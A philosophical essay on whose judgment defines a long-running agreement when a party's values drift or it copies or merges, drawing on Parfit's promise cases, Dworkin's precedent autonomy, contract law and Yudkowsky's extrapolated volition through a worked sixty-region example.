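# Whose judgment defines an agreement after the parties change, copy themselves or merge

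## What does it mean to define a promise by what someone would have concluded?

An agreement is an exchange of promises, and a promise gives the party who receives it a claim on what the other party does. Most agreements describe the promised conduct in ordinary words. If the parties later disagree about what a word covers, they settle it themselves or go to a court or an arbitrator. A less common option is to write into the agreement that a term covers whatever one named party would conclude it covers after thinking the matter through. For example, a lease might forbid any alteration that the owner, on reflection, would find ugly. We can call such a term a judgment clause.

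In a two-year lease the clause is harmless, since the owner at the end is much the same person as at the start. But an agreement may have to last for centuries, and the party whose judgment defines it may be a state, a church, a family, or some being that lives far longer than people do now. Over that time the party may come to value different things, divide, merge with another party, or die out and leave only heirs. "What the owner would conclude" then has several possible answers, depending on which version or successor counts as the owner.

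The signatory is the party as it was when it made the agreement. The reference version is the version of a party whose judgment a judgment clause refers to, and it may or may not be the signatory. Philosophers and lawyers have written very little about how to choose a reference version, but a great deal about the related subjects of promises, personal identity, the medical instructions people leave for their own future incapacity, treaties that outlive the states that signed them, bargaining, and preferences that change.

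### Why not write a definition?

Common-law courts give little weight to anyone's private judgment about what disputed words mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* (2021), they generally hold parties to the "objective" meaning of their words, roughly what a reasonable person in the listener's place would have taken them to mean. An American judge wrote in 1911 that a party's private intention would not matter even if twenty bishops testified to it, unless there was a mutual mistake or something similar. Courts also make vague terms precise. In a 1933 case, an employer had promised an employee "reasonable recognition" for his inventions, and the court worked out what payment that meant. If a sales contract mentions no price, a court can supply the market price.

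This method needs a court with authority over both sides, which two sovereign powers may not have. It also needs a community that keeps using the words in about the same way. The usual meaning of "cruel" four hundred years from now will be whatever people then mean by it, so a court that applied that meaning would only be handing the decision to a different set of changing minds. A party may also not want the usual meaning. Someone who gives up land on condition that the new owner treats the animals there decently may have stricter ideas about animals than the neighbors do, and may have agreed only because the condition followed those ideas.

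Even a much longer definition would leave gaps, because a text records so little of what its writers think. *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), a study of whether advanced AI would make it possible to build institutions that last for millions of years, uses the Bible as an example. The people who wrote it have far more influence today than people who lived before writing, yet nobody can now work out what they would have thought about moral dilemmas created by new technologies, because they did not record their views in enough detail. A drafter could likewise list every cruelty known at the time and still give no guidance on a practice invented two centuries later. Forethought adds that a mind preserved whole could be asked directly.

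The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a related objection in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), where he considers what goal people should give to an extremely powerful AI. He argues against giving it a short list of moral principles. He imagines human motivation as a sum of hundreds of components. A list that transfers rough versions of ten of them goes wrong wherever a rough version departs from the original, and it loses all the others completely. The argument applies less strongly to ordinary agreements, because Yudkowsky is writing about a machine with no human background to fill the gaps, while two parties who understand one another can leave a lot unsaid. But the longer the agreement runs, the less they can count on that shared understanding, since both are changing.

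One large advantage of a definition over a judgment clause is that the party bound by it can read it, instead of having to predict what someone would conclude. A judgment clause can cover cases nobody foresaw, but whether that justifies the added uncertainty depends on how predictable the judgment is, and so on whose judgment it is.

### Whose mind, what reflection, what information

An example from Yudkowsky helps explain the phrase "on reflection" in such a clause. Fred is choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond, and he guesses wrong and asks for the empty one. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is the box he asks for, and his volition is the box he would have asked for if he had known where the diamond was. A judgment clause refers to volition in this sense. It therefore bars a way of keeping animals that the named party called harmless at signing but would have judged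 cruel on learning how much pain the animals were in.

Courts occasionally reason in the same way. A doctor who saves an unconscious patient can claim payment although the patient never agreed to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contract law explains that this is justified because the patient would have consented if she could have. The case is easy because almost anyone would consent to having their life saved, and because the patient has the same values when she wakes up an hour later as when she passed out, so the court doesn't have to choose between her earlier and later judgment.

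For harder cases, "what the party would conclude" is incomplete until the parties specify whose mind the reflection starts from, what the reflection consists of, and what information the mind receives. Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* specifies all three in its proposal that an advanced AI do what people would want it to do. The reflection starts from the minds of currently existing humans. It consists of thinking as fast as the AI and considering all the arguments, with better self-knowledge and self-control, and the humans are given everything the AI knows.

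A version of the party from centuries ago can't judge a new practice until it learns what the practice is, which may take a lot of background. Forethought, discussing how an institution might bring back an earlier version of a mind for advice, notes that the mind's conclusions may depend on how it learns that background. It suggests waking several copies, informing them in different ways, letting some of them advise on how to inform the others, and then having them all discuss the question.

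The amount of reflection matters at least as much. Yudkowsky measures it as "distance". At short distance, the person would readily agree with the conclusion if somebody explained it. At medium distance, the person would find it obvious, but only after long education and argument. At long distance, the person would find it incomprehensible. In one example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer, and Yudkowsky asks what Fred would want the code of an AI to be. Answering requires imagining Fred after years of schooling. Different possible Freds would emerge with different answers, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of them. He thinks only short distances are safe between human beings. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's real will over his protests.

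He also proposed that distant selves should have more power to forbid than to command. His example is a far-future humanity that values cheesecake enormously for reasons no one alive can follow. This may be no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably is a reason to stop people destroying the cheesecake that exists. I doubt the proposal shows that a promise never to do something cruel could safely rest on quite distant reflection, even though such a promise has the form of a prohibition.

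In Yudkowsky's picture, humanity restrains itself and bears the consequences of its own caution, whereas in an agreement the prohibition falls on the other party. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky changed the rule from part of the core proposal to an optional addition.

The choice of a reference version determines only whose mind the reflection starts from. It wouldn't matter if every starting mind reached the same conclusions after enough reflection. Forethought thinks this is possible, for instance if some form of moral realism is true (the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks). Yudkowsky leaves the question open. Nobody has shown that different minds would converge, and parties who have to sign an agreement now can't wait to find out.

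The clause also cannot leave the choice to reflection by naming "whichever version of the party the party would choose on reflection", because some version has to make that choice and the clause doesn't say which. Yudkowsky's own proposal has the same problem. He concedes that the programmers choose the starting point, even if humanity later rewrites everything else.

### An example with sixty regions

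Suppose A and B are two long-lived powers. A cedes territory to B, leaving B with 60 regions, and in return B promises never to do anything there that A would, on reflection, judge cruel. B has plans for all 60 regions. The signatory, A as it was at signing, would judge the plans cruel in 10 of them. Centuries later A has changed and would judge the plans cruel in 30, including the same 10. Assume that both versions of A reflect in the same way and have the same information, so the difference between 10 and 30 comes entirely from the change in A.

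There are four candidate rules for choosing the reference version:

- Signing-time rule: the reference version is the party as it was at signing.
- Current-version rule: the reference version is the party as it is when the question arises.
- Endorsed-change rule: a later version counts only if it came about through changes that earlier versions approve.
- Joint rule: several versions or copies must decide together, by agreement or by vote.

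B gives up its plans in 10 of its 60 regions under the signing-time rule and in 30 under the current-version rule, and goes ahead in the rest. So the outcome in 20 regions, a third of the total, depends on the choice of rule. A and B can have this dispute even if they agree on the text, the facts about the plans, and what each version of A would conclude.

B will favor the signing-time rule because it bargained with a particular A, whose standards it could study beforehand, and set its price accordingly. A can answer that the clause names A, that A is still there, and that anyone who wants A's judgment can ask A instead of reconstructing a mind that no longer exists. Nothing in the example so far decides between these arguments.

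The example doesn't give enough facts to apply the other rules. For the endorsed-change rule, we would need to know how A got from 10 regions to 30 and which kinds of change the earlier A approved. Forethought similarly thinks institutions might well be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. For the joint rule, we would need to know which versions take part and how they vote.

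### Release and reinterpretation

The person who receives a promise can usually release the person who made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes several theories that allow this. For the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, the person who receives a promise gains a "temporary authority or sovereignty" over the other's will in some specific matter. For T. M. Scanlon, someone who has led another person to expect something has a duty to do it unless that person consents to its not being done. David Owens argues that people want this kind of authority for its own sake. If you promise me a lift home, for example, I gain the right to require you to drive me.

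Release is giving up a right under the agreement. If A releases B from the promise in 4 of the 10 regions, B may go ahead in 54 regions instead of 50, and of the two parties only A loses anything. Reinterpretation is a change in what the parties take the agreement to require, and it can favor either of them. If the promise is reinterpreted to cover 30 regions instead of 10, B loses 20 regions without having agreed to anything new. In Owens's example, the passenger may say "don't bother, I'll walk", but she may not announce next week that "home" now means a town two hours further on.

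A would reply that a judgment clause allows this. On its account, B promised to follow A's judgment, knowing that judgments change, rather than to stay out of 10 listed regions. That describes the clause fairly if "A" meant whatever A became. If "A" meant A as it was when B made the promise, B accepted only the uncertainty about what that party would conclude. The word "A" doesn't settle which was meant. Appealing to the authority that a promise confers doesn't settle it either, because the dispute is about how far that authority reaches.

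However, A's power to release B from the promise makes the signing-time rule less rigid. If the current A holds that power, as people ordinarily do with promises made to them years ago, it can lower the number of barred regions below 10 whenever it likes, and it needs B's agreement only to raise it. So only an A whose standards have become stricter has reason to complain, since an A with laxer standards can release B from the restrictions it no longer wants.

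The power to release someone from a promise may have limits. Pruss (2015), a philosopher writing on his blog, imagines a manager who promises to fire an employee if he is once more inexcusably late to a meeting with upper management. Pruss argues that if the employee could release the manager after being late, the promise would have been pointless, so either it was never a promise or the recipient can't release the maker of every promise. He explores the second option. This is one intuition about one case, and a skeptic could say that the manager had merely issued a threat. Still, it bears on A and B. A may have asked for the clause partly to guard against its own future indifference to cruelty. If so, a later, more indifferent A would defeat that purpose by waiving the clause, much as the employee would by releasing the manager. The inhabitants of the 60 regions would also have a stake in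 a waiver, although they signed nothing.

### Ways a party can change

The later A could differ from the signatory for different reasons. Drift is an unplanned change in a party's values, such as a slow shift in a people's morals over several generations. Self-modification is a party's deliberate change to its own values or ways of reasoning. In copying, one party becomes two or more, each of which carries on from the original. In merger, two or more parties become one, which carries on from all of them. In descent, the original is gone, and successors that it produced or raised remain. A signatory and all its later versions, copies and descendants make up a lineage.

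The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of the direct links between a person at two times, such as memories, intentions carried out, lasting beliefs and goals, and similarity of character. These links come in degrees. Continuity is a chain of strong, overlapping connections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* explains the difference with a case from Thomas Reid. A retired general remembers capturing an enemy standard as a young officer, and the officer remembered stealing apples as a boy, but the general no longer remembers the apples. In terms of memory, the general is continuous with the boy but has no direct connection to him.

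Drift weakens psychological connectedness but leaves continuity intact, and Parfit had this kind of gradual change in mind when he wrote about promises. Self-modification can cut many psychological connections at once. Copying is a problem because, on the psychological account of identity described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later person is the same as an earlier one only if he is uniquely continuous with him, and two equally good copies can't both meet that condition. Descendants may share much of their ancestor's character but usually lack the overlapping chain of connections that continuity requires. These points concern individual people, whereas a state or a church has memories and intentions only in a looser sense, through its archives, its offices and the people who fill them. In the example, A could have reached 30 regions through drift, self-modification, copying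 or descendants, and B couldn't tell which from the number alone.

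## Can a party whose values have drifted still say what it agreed to?

Suppose A drifted from 10 regions to 30 so gradually that no historian could name the decade in which it happened. B can resist the stricter standard in two ways. It can claim that the power now objecting is no longer the party that received the promise, and so has no more right than a stranger to interpret it. Or it can accept that A is still A but deny that A's present opinion determines what B owes. These objections need separate answers, because even if A proves that it is the same party, it still has to show that the clause refers to what it thinks now.

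Philosophers have written far more about identity than about whose opinion counts, and many of them start from an example by Derek Parfit.

### The Russian and his wife

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit imagines a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse consent if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man making the request is only his later self. When his ideals do fade, the husband asks his wife to revoke the document and tells her that he releases her from her promise.

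Ordinarily the husband could release his wife from her promise. Parfit accepts that the recipient of a promise can always cancel it if he is of sound mind, whatever the promise was about. He considers an apparent exception, in which you ask a friend never to give you cigarettes even if you beg for them. The friend may ignore the begging, but only because addiction clouds your judgment, and the same goes for extreme pain or temptation. The middle-aged husband has stopped being a socialist, but nothing like this clouds his judgment. So if his wife is still bound by the promise, Parfit thinks it must be because she made it, in some sense, to somebody else. Her position then resembles that of a person who promised a man now dead to help his children, since nobody remains who could cancel the promise.

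Parfit means "somebody else" as more than a figure of speech, because he thinks personal identity consists in psychological connections, which can be strong or weak. He compares a person with a nation. It may have been unclear whether the same nation survived the Norman Conquest, but once we know how far its people and political system carried on, there is nothing left to find out. He also makes the moral assumption that when an important fact holds to a lesser degree, we can more plausibly treat it as less important, and in extreme cases as not important at all. Most people already reason this way about family, thinking they owe less to distant relatives than to close ones. By the same reasoning, a husband with only weak connections to the young socialist has a weaker claim to speak for him.

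The comparison with nations suits A and B, since either may be a nation. But Parfit says that his account of identity only makes such moral claims more plausible and doesn't entail them. Perhaps children inherit their parents' commitments, and if that idea makes sense, later selves could inherit the commitments of earlier ones too. At its plainest, "later self" means only that the connections to the earlier self have weakened. So to conclude that A has lost its say because it has changed enormously, B needs a further argument that this kind of change takes rights away.

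Connectedness also does not fall steadily. Parfit says in a note that old men can be closer to themselves as children than to themselves as youths. Similarly, A might be closer to the signatory in its fourth century, after a religious revival, than in its second. If A's say over the agreement depended on connectedness, A would lose that say and later regain it, and B would have to keep measuring how connected A was to the signatory.

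Parfit also noticed that it is easier to protect a promise against changes in its recipient than against changes in its maker. The recipient can ask for the promise in the form "I shall help you, and all your later selves", and then no change in his character will undermine it. The maker can say that he and all his later selves will help, but one can plausibly reply that he has bound only his present self. Parfit therefore thinks that his account of identity supports people who believe that only short-term promises carry moral weight. This result is awkward for anyone drafting an agreement to last for centuries, and it is the source of the difficulty with the Russian example.

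### Beck's reply

Simon Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, accepts Parfit's view of promising for the sake of argument and tries to show that the Russian's plan fails on that view. Only the self that received a promise can cancel it, which is why the wife refuses to let her husband revoke the document. But the view also holds that one self can't bind another by promising. The land that the young man signs away will come to the middle-aged man, and if the middle-aged man is a different self, the young one has committed somebody else's inheritance. Beck says the young man may sign away only what his present self would inherit, and then the question of revoking the document would never arise. Parfit could keep the rule about cancelling and drop the rule about binding if he could show a relevant difference between them, but both come from the same account of persons.

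Beck next considers the wife. We can assume that about twenty years pass between her promise and her husband's request. Parfit, who retells the story in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), wrote there that he could remember very little of his own experiences from twenty years earlier. If that much time made the husband a new self, it probably made the wife one too, and her new self never promised anything.

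Beck concedes that the wife may instead be the same self with weaker connections to her past, in which case she keeps some of her obligation. But the husband kept some of his memories, character traits and projects when he lost his socialism, and she made her promise to the whole man, "not only to the socialist aspect of him". So he retains some power to release her. Beck says it is "anybody's guess" whether her remaining obligation and his remaining power cancel each other out.

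Beck's last complication is that the document requires the consent of the Russian's wife. Marriage rests on a promise, so if the woman is a new self, her vows no longer bind her, she is not his wife, and nobody can give the consent. If she is the same self but her husband is a new one, then the man she married has in effect died, and she is his widow. Beck is partly joking at Parfit's expense, but the hazard is real for long agreements, which tend to name offices and roles ("the crown", "the synod") and so depend on commitments by other people that keep those roles filled.

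Not all of this damages the wife's position. Her promise binds only her. When she refuses, she isn't holding the older man to any promise the young man made; he just lacks a signature he needs. The harm comes from the document, which takes away his land. Parfit's defenders might say that the document disposes of property, so no rule about promises applies to it. A grandfather who leaves his money to a hospital disappoints his heirs without binding them. But the grandfather gives away what he owns, whereas the young Russian doesn't yet own the estates, and on Parfit's view the person who will inherit them is someone else. Beck is right about this, at least against anyone who takes the talk of different selves literally.

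His argument about the wife matters more for agreements like the one between A and B. B would like to say that A has drifted too far to still be the party that received the promise. But the same centuries have passed for B. Any test of connectedness strict enough to remove A from the agreement would probably remove B as well, and then there would be no promise left to interpret. That might suit B, because A ceded the territory at the start and has nothing more to perform, while B's obligations last as long as it holds the land. If enough change on either side dissolves the promise, B keeps all 60 regions and owes nothing for them, so under such a rule each party would want to perform last.

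So B can't appeal to weak connections to establish the signing-time rule and hold the agreement at 10 regions. That appeal gives B no better claim to be the party that made the promise than it gives A to be the party that received it.

The wife might still refuse because of what the young man asked for, without believing that he has ceased to exist. He foresaw that he might change his mind and wanted protection against that. Parfit rules this out by holding that the content of a promise can never stop the recipient from cancelling it, but Pruss's example of the manager who promised to fire a late employee gives some reason to doubt that this is always true. If a person can give up the power to cancel, the Russian gave it up, and the wife may hold him to that even if he is the same man. This explanation also still applies to her after many years, because she is still the woman who promised,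 just as he is still the man who asked.

### Why people ask for promises at all

Daniel Palmer's *Parfit, the Reductionist View, and Moral Commitment* gives a simpler reason for not tying promises to connectedness. We ask people for promises mainly because we expect them to change. If a promise were fully binding only while its maker's mind stayed the same, nobody would need one, because the maker would be willing to do it anyway.

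Palmer illustrates this with a struggling artist who is about to jump off a bridge when a wealthy investor stops him. The investor offers to use his money and influence to make the artist's career, and asks only for the promise of a favor if he ever needs one. Years later the artist is rich and famous, and the investor, ruined by dishonest employees, is living on the street and asks him for help. By Parfit's standards little of the promise remains on either side, because each man is barely connected to who he was on the bridge. Palmer expects everyone to find it repugnant if the artist refuses to help.

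He also asks what it could mean to be under an obligation to some degree. If I promise to keep a secret and my connection to my past self weakens, am I now only somewhat obliged to keep it? In the example with the regions, a half-strength promise might require B to stay out of 5 regions instead of 10, or to stay out of all 10 unless it has a moderately good reason to go in. Measuring B's connection to its past more precisely would not help anyone choose between these. Palmer finds most of Parfit's account of identity convincing, but he concludes that in practice we have to treat promises as holding between whole persons, whatever persons ultimately are. Where a change of mind or circumstances does seem to excuse someone, as with a soldier who gives up secrets under torture, he thinks we can explain the excuse by other moral considerations that outweigh the promise.

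Palmer is persuasive about standing. A gave up territory to get a promise that would outlast changes in B, so it would be strange if those changes ended it. By the same reasoning, A remains the recipient through its own changes, until something more drastic than drift happens to it. This answers B's objection from identity but barely addresses the other objection, because both men could easily apply the artist's promise. A man living on the street needs help by anybody's standards. If the artist had promised "whatever you would on reflection consider a fair return", and the investor's idea of a fair return had grown as he lost his money, the example would not produce the same agreement.

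Palmer's point supports the signing-time rule only if B didn't accept an open-ended duty. The argument is that a promise exists so that the maker's later change of mind won't alter what he owes, and it would be odd if the recipient's later change of mind could alter it instead. But people often make promises that let the recipient decide later what is owed. A new employee promises, within some limits and for pay, to follow instructions that nobody has thought of yet, and she can't complain merely because her employer's tastes have changed since she was hired. Whether B accepted a duty of that kind again depends on what "A" meant in the clause.

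### Changing one's mind and the law of contract

A will probably resent the suggestion that its new standards are a kind of decay. The young Russian in *Reasons and Persons* thinks of his possible later self that way, calling it "corrupted". In *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, the law professor Aditi Bagchi takes nearly the opposite view of people who revise their values. Bagchi argues that people reason with limited information and ability, so they should expect some of their present values to be mistaken, just as they should expect a crude instrument to mismeasure a table slightly. A perfect reasoner who knew everything might settle on a fixed set of values, but anyone else who refuses to reconsider gives up part of what it is to be an agent.

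Bagchi uses a parked car to separate two questions: whether the attendant has brought you somebody else's car, and whether your car is in the condition in which you left it. The first is about identity in the philosophers' sense, and she is concerned with the second. B can likewise object that A is a different party or that A has changed. On the view defended here, A is the same party but has changed a good deal.

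If Bagchi is right, A may be wiser at 30 regions than it was at 10, and it could ask why an early mistake should still define B's duty. That is a fair question about what would be best, but Bagchi also has an account of who should bear the loss when a party changes its mind. Promising, she thinks, favors people who want to be stable. It presupposes a self that lasts and has no room for someone who has come to reject the values behind her promise. Dori Kimel, whose defense of promising Bagchi examines, says that a cautious person can hedge her promise in advance, and that a decent recipient will often have a duty to release her if the promise turns out badly. Bagchi answers that only the earlier self can hedge, and she may have had no doubts. The recipient normally owes release because circumstances have changed, not because the maker has become a person who no longer cares.

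Contract law is more forgiving of people who change, on Bagchi's account. Courts usually order a party that breaks a contract to pay damages and don't force it to perform. The other side must take reasonable steps to limit its losses. The damages tend to fall short of the full loss, and a debtor may go bankrupt. Courts generally won't enforce a mere agreement to agree later. They go by what the parties communicated, so they don't have to guess at fixed inner intentions that the parties may never have had. Bagchi claims only that these rules suit changeable people, not that judges designed them for that purpose.

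These doctrines make it easier to leave an agreement. None of them lets a party demand more under an existing agreement because its own values have changed, and Bagchi says that contract law doesn't entitle people to impose losses on others to indulge their fickleness. If the law of ordinary contracts is any guide, A's new standards should make it easier for A to get out of an obligation but shouldn't change what it can demand from B, though A is free to buy the other 20 regions.

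In discussing Kimel, Bagchi notes that a promise can't depend on a condition that the maker alone controls, which also matters for writing a judgment clause. If I promise you a lift but keep the right to decide that you don't deserve one, I have promised nothing, and lawyers call such a promise illusory. Suppose the clause had named B as the judge, so that B promised to avoid whatever it judged cruel at the time. If B drifted far enough toward indifference, it could do as it pleased. B would still have to apply the idea of cruelty honestly, so the clause wouldn't be quite as empty as the promise of a lift, but the clause would come close as B's values shifted.

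When the clause names the recipient, as it does in our example, the opposite danger arises, and the maker's duty can grow without a clear limit. An A that comes to think fences cruel could close most of the territory. The word "cruel" gives B some protection here too, because B can refuse to follow a conclusion that nobody could honestly call a judgment about cruelty, such as one based on A's own wish to mine the land.

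Bagchi also thinks that reasonable people differ over how much constancy to aim for. Some take pride in keeping the same convictions for life, and others in having outgrown theirs. She compares this to constitutions, where some people favor the original intention and others want regular conventions or clauses that expire. She concludes that the state should not pick a side. This variety is also a reason to doubt that one reference version suits every party to a long agreement. A monastic order that treats its founder's rule as final would presumably want its clause to refer to the founding generation, while a federation that expects its citizens to become better informed and more humane would not. Both might be reasonable, but B would need to know which sort of party it was dealing with before naming a price.

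### Earlier instructions and present wishes

Doctors sometimes have to choose between the wishes of an earlier and a later version of a person. Many people write advance directives, which tell doctors how to treat them if they lose the ability to decide. Someone who has written one may later, with advanced dementia, seem to want something else.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, defends the earlier instructions. He argues that we respect people's decisions about themselves, even when we think they are choosing badly, because autonomy makes each person responsible for shaping a life according to his own character and convictions. A decision about how one's life should end is a central part of that. Someone who signs a directive against prolonging her life in dementia is judging her life as a whole, and she may think that a long final stage of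 helplessness would spoil it. Dworkin rejects the common explanation that we respect people's decisions because they generally know their own interests best. On that explanation, directives would deserve little respect, since people are poor judges of circumstances they have never been in, and their preferences will have changed by the time they get there. It also doesn't explain why we let people smoke even if they themselves believe they would be better off not smoking, or why we let a patient give up treatment so that somebody else can have it.

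Dworkin considers a Jehovah's Witness, whose religion forbids blood transfusions. While well, the Witness signs a document telling doctors not to give him one even if he asks. Then he has an accident, needs blood and pleads for it. If he is in his right mind and has simply found that he wants to live, Dworkin says the doctors should give it to him, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. But if the accident has deranged him, and the doctors expect him to recover his senses and be appalled at what they did, Dworkin thinks the transfusion would violate his autonomy. The Witness asks for blood and will regret it in both cases, but only a man in his right mind can change his decision, so the deranged man's earlier decision stands. Dworkin calls the right to have such past decisions respected precedent autonomy.

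Dworkin admits that his view has severe consequences. A patient with dementia may beg for treatment that would keep him alive, and his right to autonomy would require doctors to refuse because of a document he signed years earlier. Doctors may have other good reasons to treat him, such as common humanity, but Dworkin thinks this would override the patient's autonomy.

Dworkin's doctor and Parfit's Russian wife both disregard what the person in front of them is asking for, but for opposite reasons. The wife doubts that her husband is the person to whom she made her promise. The doctor assumes that the patient with dementia is the same person who signed the directive, so the directive is the patient's own. Otherwise it would be one person's instruction to let another die, and Dworkin says he would have to give up many of his conclusions if the assumption were wrong.

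The most discussed example in this debate is Margo, a real woman whom Dworkin described in a later book, *Life's Dominion* (1993). According to Bae (2018), in *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients*, the medical student Andrew Firlik met Margo when her dementia was advanced, and found her severely incapacitated and also "one of the happiest people I have known". Dworkin asks us to imagine that Margo had once signed a directive refusing all but palliative treatment if she developed dementia, because she thought a life without self-awareness was not worth living. He thinks doctors should follow the directive, however happy she is now.

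Rebecca Dresser (1995) disagrees in *Dworkin on Dementia*. She argues that when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives, doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten their death, though she isn't proposing to abolish directives. Her case is strongest for someone like Margo, who would lose something of value for the sake of opinions she no longer holds. Dworkin can reply that a directive gives the patient no real control if doctors follow it only when she is miserable, since they would hardly prolong her life against her interests anyway.

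Other critics dispute Dworkin's claim that people with serious dementia have lost the capacity that autonomy protects. Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, argues that many can still value things, not merely want them, and so may still be capable of autonomy. *Advance decisions in dementia*, an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, holds that such patients keep some right to have their present choices respected because choosing gives them a sense of liberty. If either is right, a patient's present wishes can count against her earlier ones even if she has much less than the capacity Dworkin requires, which is to organize a whole life around coherent convictions.

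These disagreements hardly affect A's case, though they matter a great deal in Margo's. Drift has made A stricter about animals but has not impaired its ability to reason. A resembles the Witness who is in his right mind and no longer wants to die. Dworkin would let that man's latest decision prevail, and so would his critics, who require less of a person before honoring a current decision. So both sides of the medical debate favor the current version of A on questions that are A's own to decide, and B cannot rely on Dworkin's defense of the earlier self.

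A large change in a party's values doesn't by itself seem to show that the party has lost the capacity to say what it agreed to, though B might find a little support for that view in Dworkin. He describes patients who have lost the capacity for autonomy because their choices contradict one another or show no coherent character, and adds that the same may "perhaps" be true of patients whose choices are radically discontinuous with the values of their previous lives. If so, B could argue that no sane A would forbid 30 regions when the old A forbade only 10, and the current A would lose its say just by disagreeing with its predecessor. But a convert or a disillusioned socialist can be as competent as anyone, and to say otherwise is to assume the signing-time rule that B is arguing for. A better test would look at how the party reasons now, not at how far its conclusions have moved.

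### What someone would have decided

Dworkin ends by distinguishing precedent autonomy from speculation about what a patient would have wanted, which courts had confused with it. In one American case, a family persuaded a judge to stop a man's treatment by arguing that he had been vigorous and loved physical activity, and so would not have wanted to live as he was. Dworkin thinks such speculation can help show what is good for the patient, but it doesn't exercise his autonomy, because he never made a decision himself. Autonomy is meant to let people make their own lives, and others can't do that for them by working out which decision would have fitted them best.

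Every judgment clause depends on what a party would have concluded, but its authority comes from the parties' actual choice of a standard. A decided, and B agreed, that A's own conclusion on reflection would settle what counts as cruel. B can therefore have reason to give up a region because of a conclusion A never actually reached, since reconstructing that conclusion only applies the standard they chose. A is closer to a patient who writes "ask my sister what I would have wanted" than to one who wrote nothing. But if nobody at the signing considered whether "A" would include a later A with different values, there was no decision on that point, and a judge who supplies one is relying on the kind of hypothetical decision Dworkin objects to.

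The question is hardest when a document leaves something to its author's own later judgment. In 2016 a Dutch doctor ended the life of a woman with dementia based on a request she had written earlier, and in 2019 a court acquitted the doctor. Such requests are much harder to apply if the writer also wants to choose the moment. A woman might write that she wants euthanasia if she develops dementia, "when I judge that the time has come", and then lose the ability to make that judgment as the dementia advances. Her doctors could read the request in at least three ways. They can say that the condition has not been met and never will be, so the request has lapsed. They can treat what she says and does now, such as asking to go home or pushing away food, as the nearest thing to her judgment. Or they can ask what she would have thought of her present state when she wrote the request.

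In effect, the woman wrote a judgment clause under the current-version rule, and now no current version of her can judge. Treating the request as lapsed takes her words at face value and respects many people's wish that nobody else pick the day, but it defeats the purpose of writing about dementia at all. Asking what she would have thought when she wrote the request preserves that purpose, but it implicitly replaces the current-version rule with the signing-time rule. That is a large change to infer when her life is at stake, and the doctors who make it should have more to go on than the general drift of the document. Her conversations with her family would help, as would any sign that she had thought about losing the ability to choose.

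States and churches can reach the same condition. A might fall into civil war with two governments, or become so disorganized that no institution can say what A concludes. If the clause depends on the current A's judgment and A has none, B will say that no region is closed. A's people will say that the clause should fall back on the standards of the A that signed. The drafters could have settled this in a sentence, and their silence doesn't strongly favor either reading. But the collapse of A's government doesn't protect the animals from cruelty, so falling back on the signing-time standards seems closer to the clause's purpose.

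### Cancelling a promise and redefining it

In nearly all of these cases, the words are clear and the question is whether the later person can set them aside. The Russian doesn't deny that his wife promised to refuse. The Witness knows what his document says, and neither Margo's supporters nor her opponents dispute what her imagined directive requires. These cases are therefore good evidence about release and much weaker evidence about reinterpretation.

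Suppose that 100 peasant families live on the Russian's estates and that his document instead gives land to each family that the owner would, on reflection, consider deserving. The young socialist would name 90 of them. The middle-aged man, after equally careful reflection, would name 4. He doesn't need his wife's consent, because he is applying the document rather than revoking it. The young man's precautions stop his older self from getting the document revoked, but not from interpreting it differently. If he had good reason to ask his wife to promise to refuse, he also has good reason to define "deserving" by his judgment at the time of writing.

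In this version the drifted husband gains 86 families' land by his reinterpretation. B would lose 20 regions to A's reinterpretation in the same way, whereas it would lose nothing from a release by A. So the reasons for letting a competent later self cancel old arrangements, which Parfit, Dworkin and Bagchi all accept in some form, don't extend to letting it redefine them. People may change their minds about their own affairs when any loss falls on themselves, as when the Witness asks for blood and his doctors lose nothing that they were counting on.

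A can still argue that B agreed to an open-ended standard, and B has no rebuttal if the text or the negotiations support this. Without such evidence, the better reading is the 10 regions that the signatory would have named, because the signatory's judgment was the only one both parties had before them when they settled the terms. The list of forbidden practices can still grow, because the signatory's standard, though fixed, also covers practices invented later.

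The current A is still relevant. It has the archives and the old court decisions, still uses many of the same words, and probably understands the signatory better than B does. Even if A's present opinion doesn't determine what B owes, it can be evidence of it. Parfit's degrees of connectedness are useful here after all, since a party closely connected to the signatory is a better witness to what the signatory would have thought. How good a witness A is depends on the direction of its drift. Because A has only become stricter, the signatory would have accepted any plan that A now accepts, so B can rely completely on A's approval of 30 regions. A's objections to the other 30 are much less reliable, because the signatory would have shared only 10 of them and A has an interest in saying that the signatory would have shared them all.

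## Does it matter how the party changed?

A could still defend its stricter standard by explaining how it arrived at 30 regions. Perhaps its people spent two centuries studying animals, debated what they had learned, and came to expect more of anyone who kept animals. B would find the standard harder to dismiss in that case than if A's governing families had all inherited a nervous disorder that made them distressed at the sight of a saddle. Both histories lead to the same 30 regions, but most people would listen to A's reasons in the first case and treat A as unwell in the second.

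This reaction rests on the view that a change in values carries authority if it came about through learning or argument, and none if it came about through manipulation or damage. The view is attractive because it requires judging only the process, not the result. A and B already disagree about how much protection animals deserve, so testing whether A's values had improved would restart the dispute. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a paper for a workshop on AI and moral philosophy, argues that AI systems should not only avoid causing illegitimate changes in people's values but also avoid preventing legitimate ones. B could violate the first duty by flooding A with propaganda against animal welfare, and the second by buying up the journals that report on animal pain.

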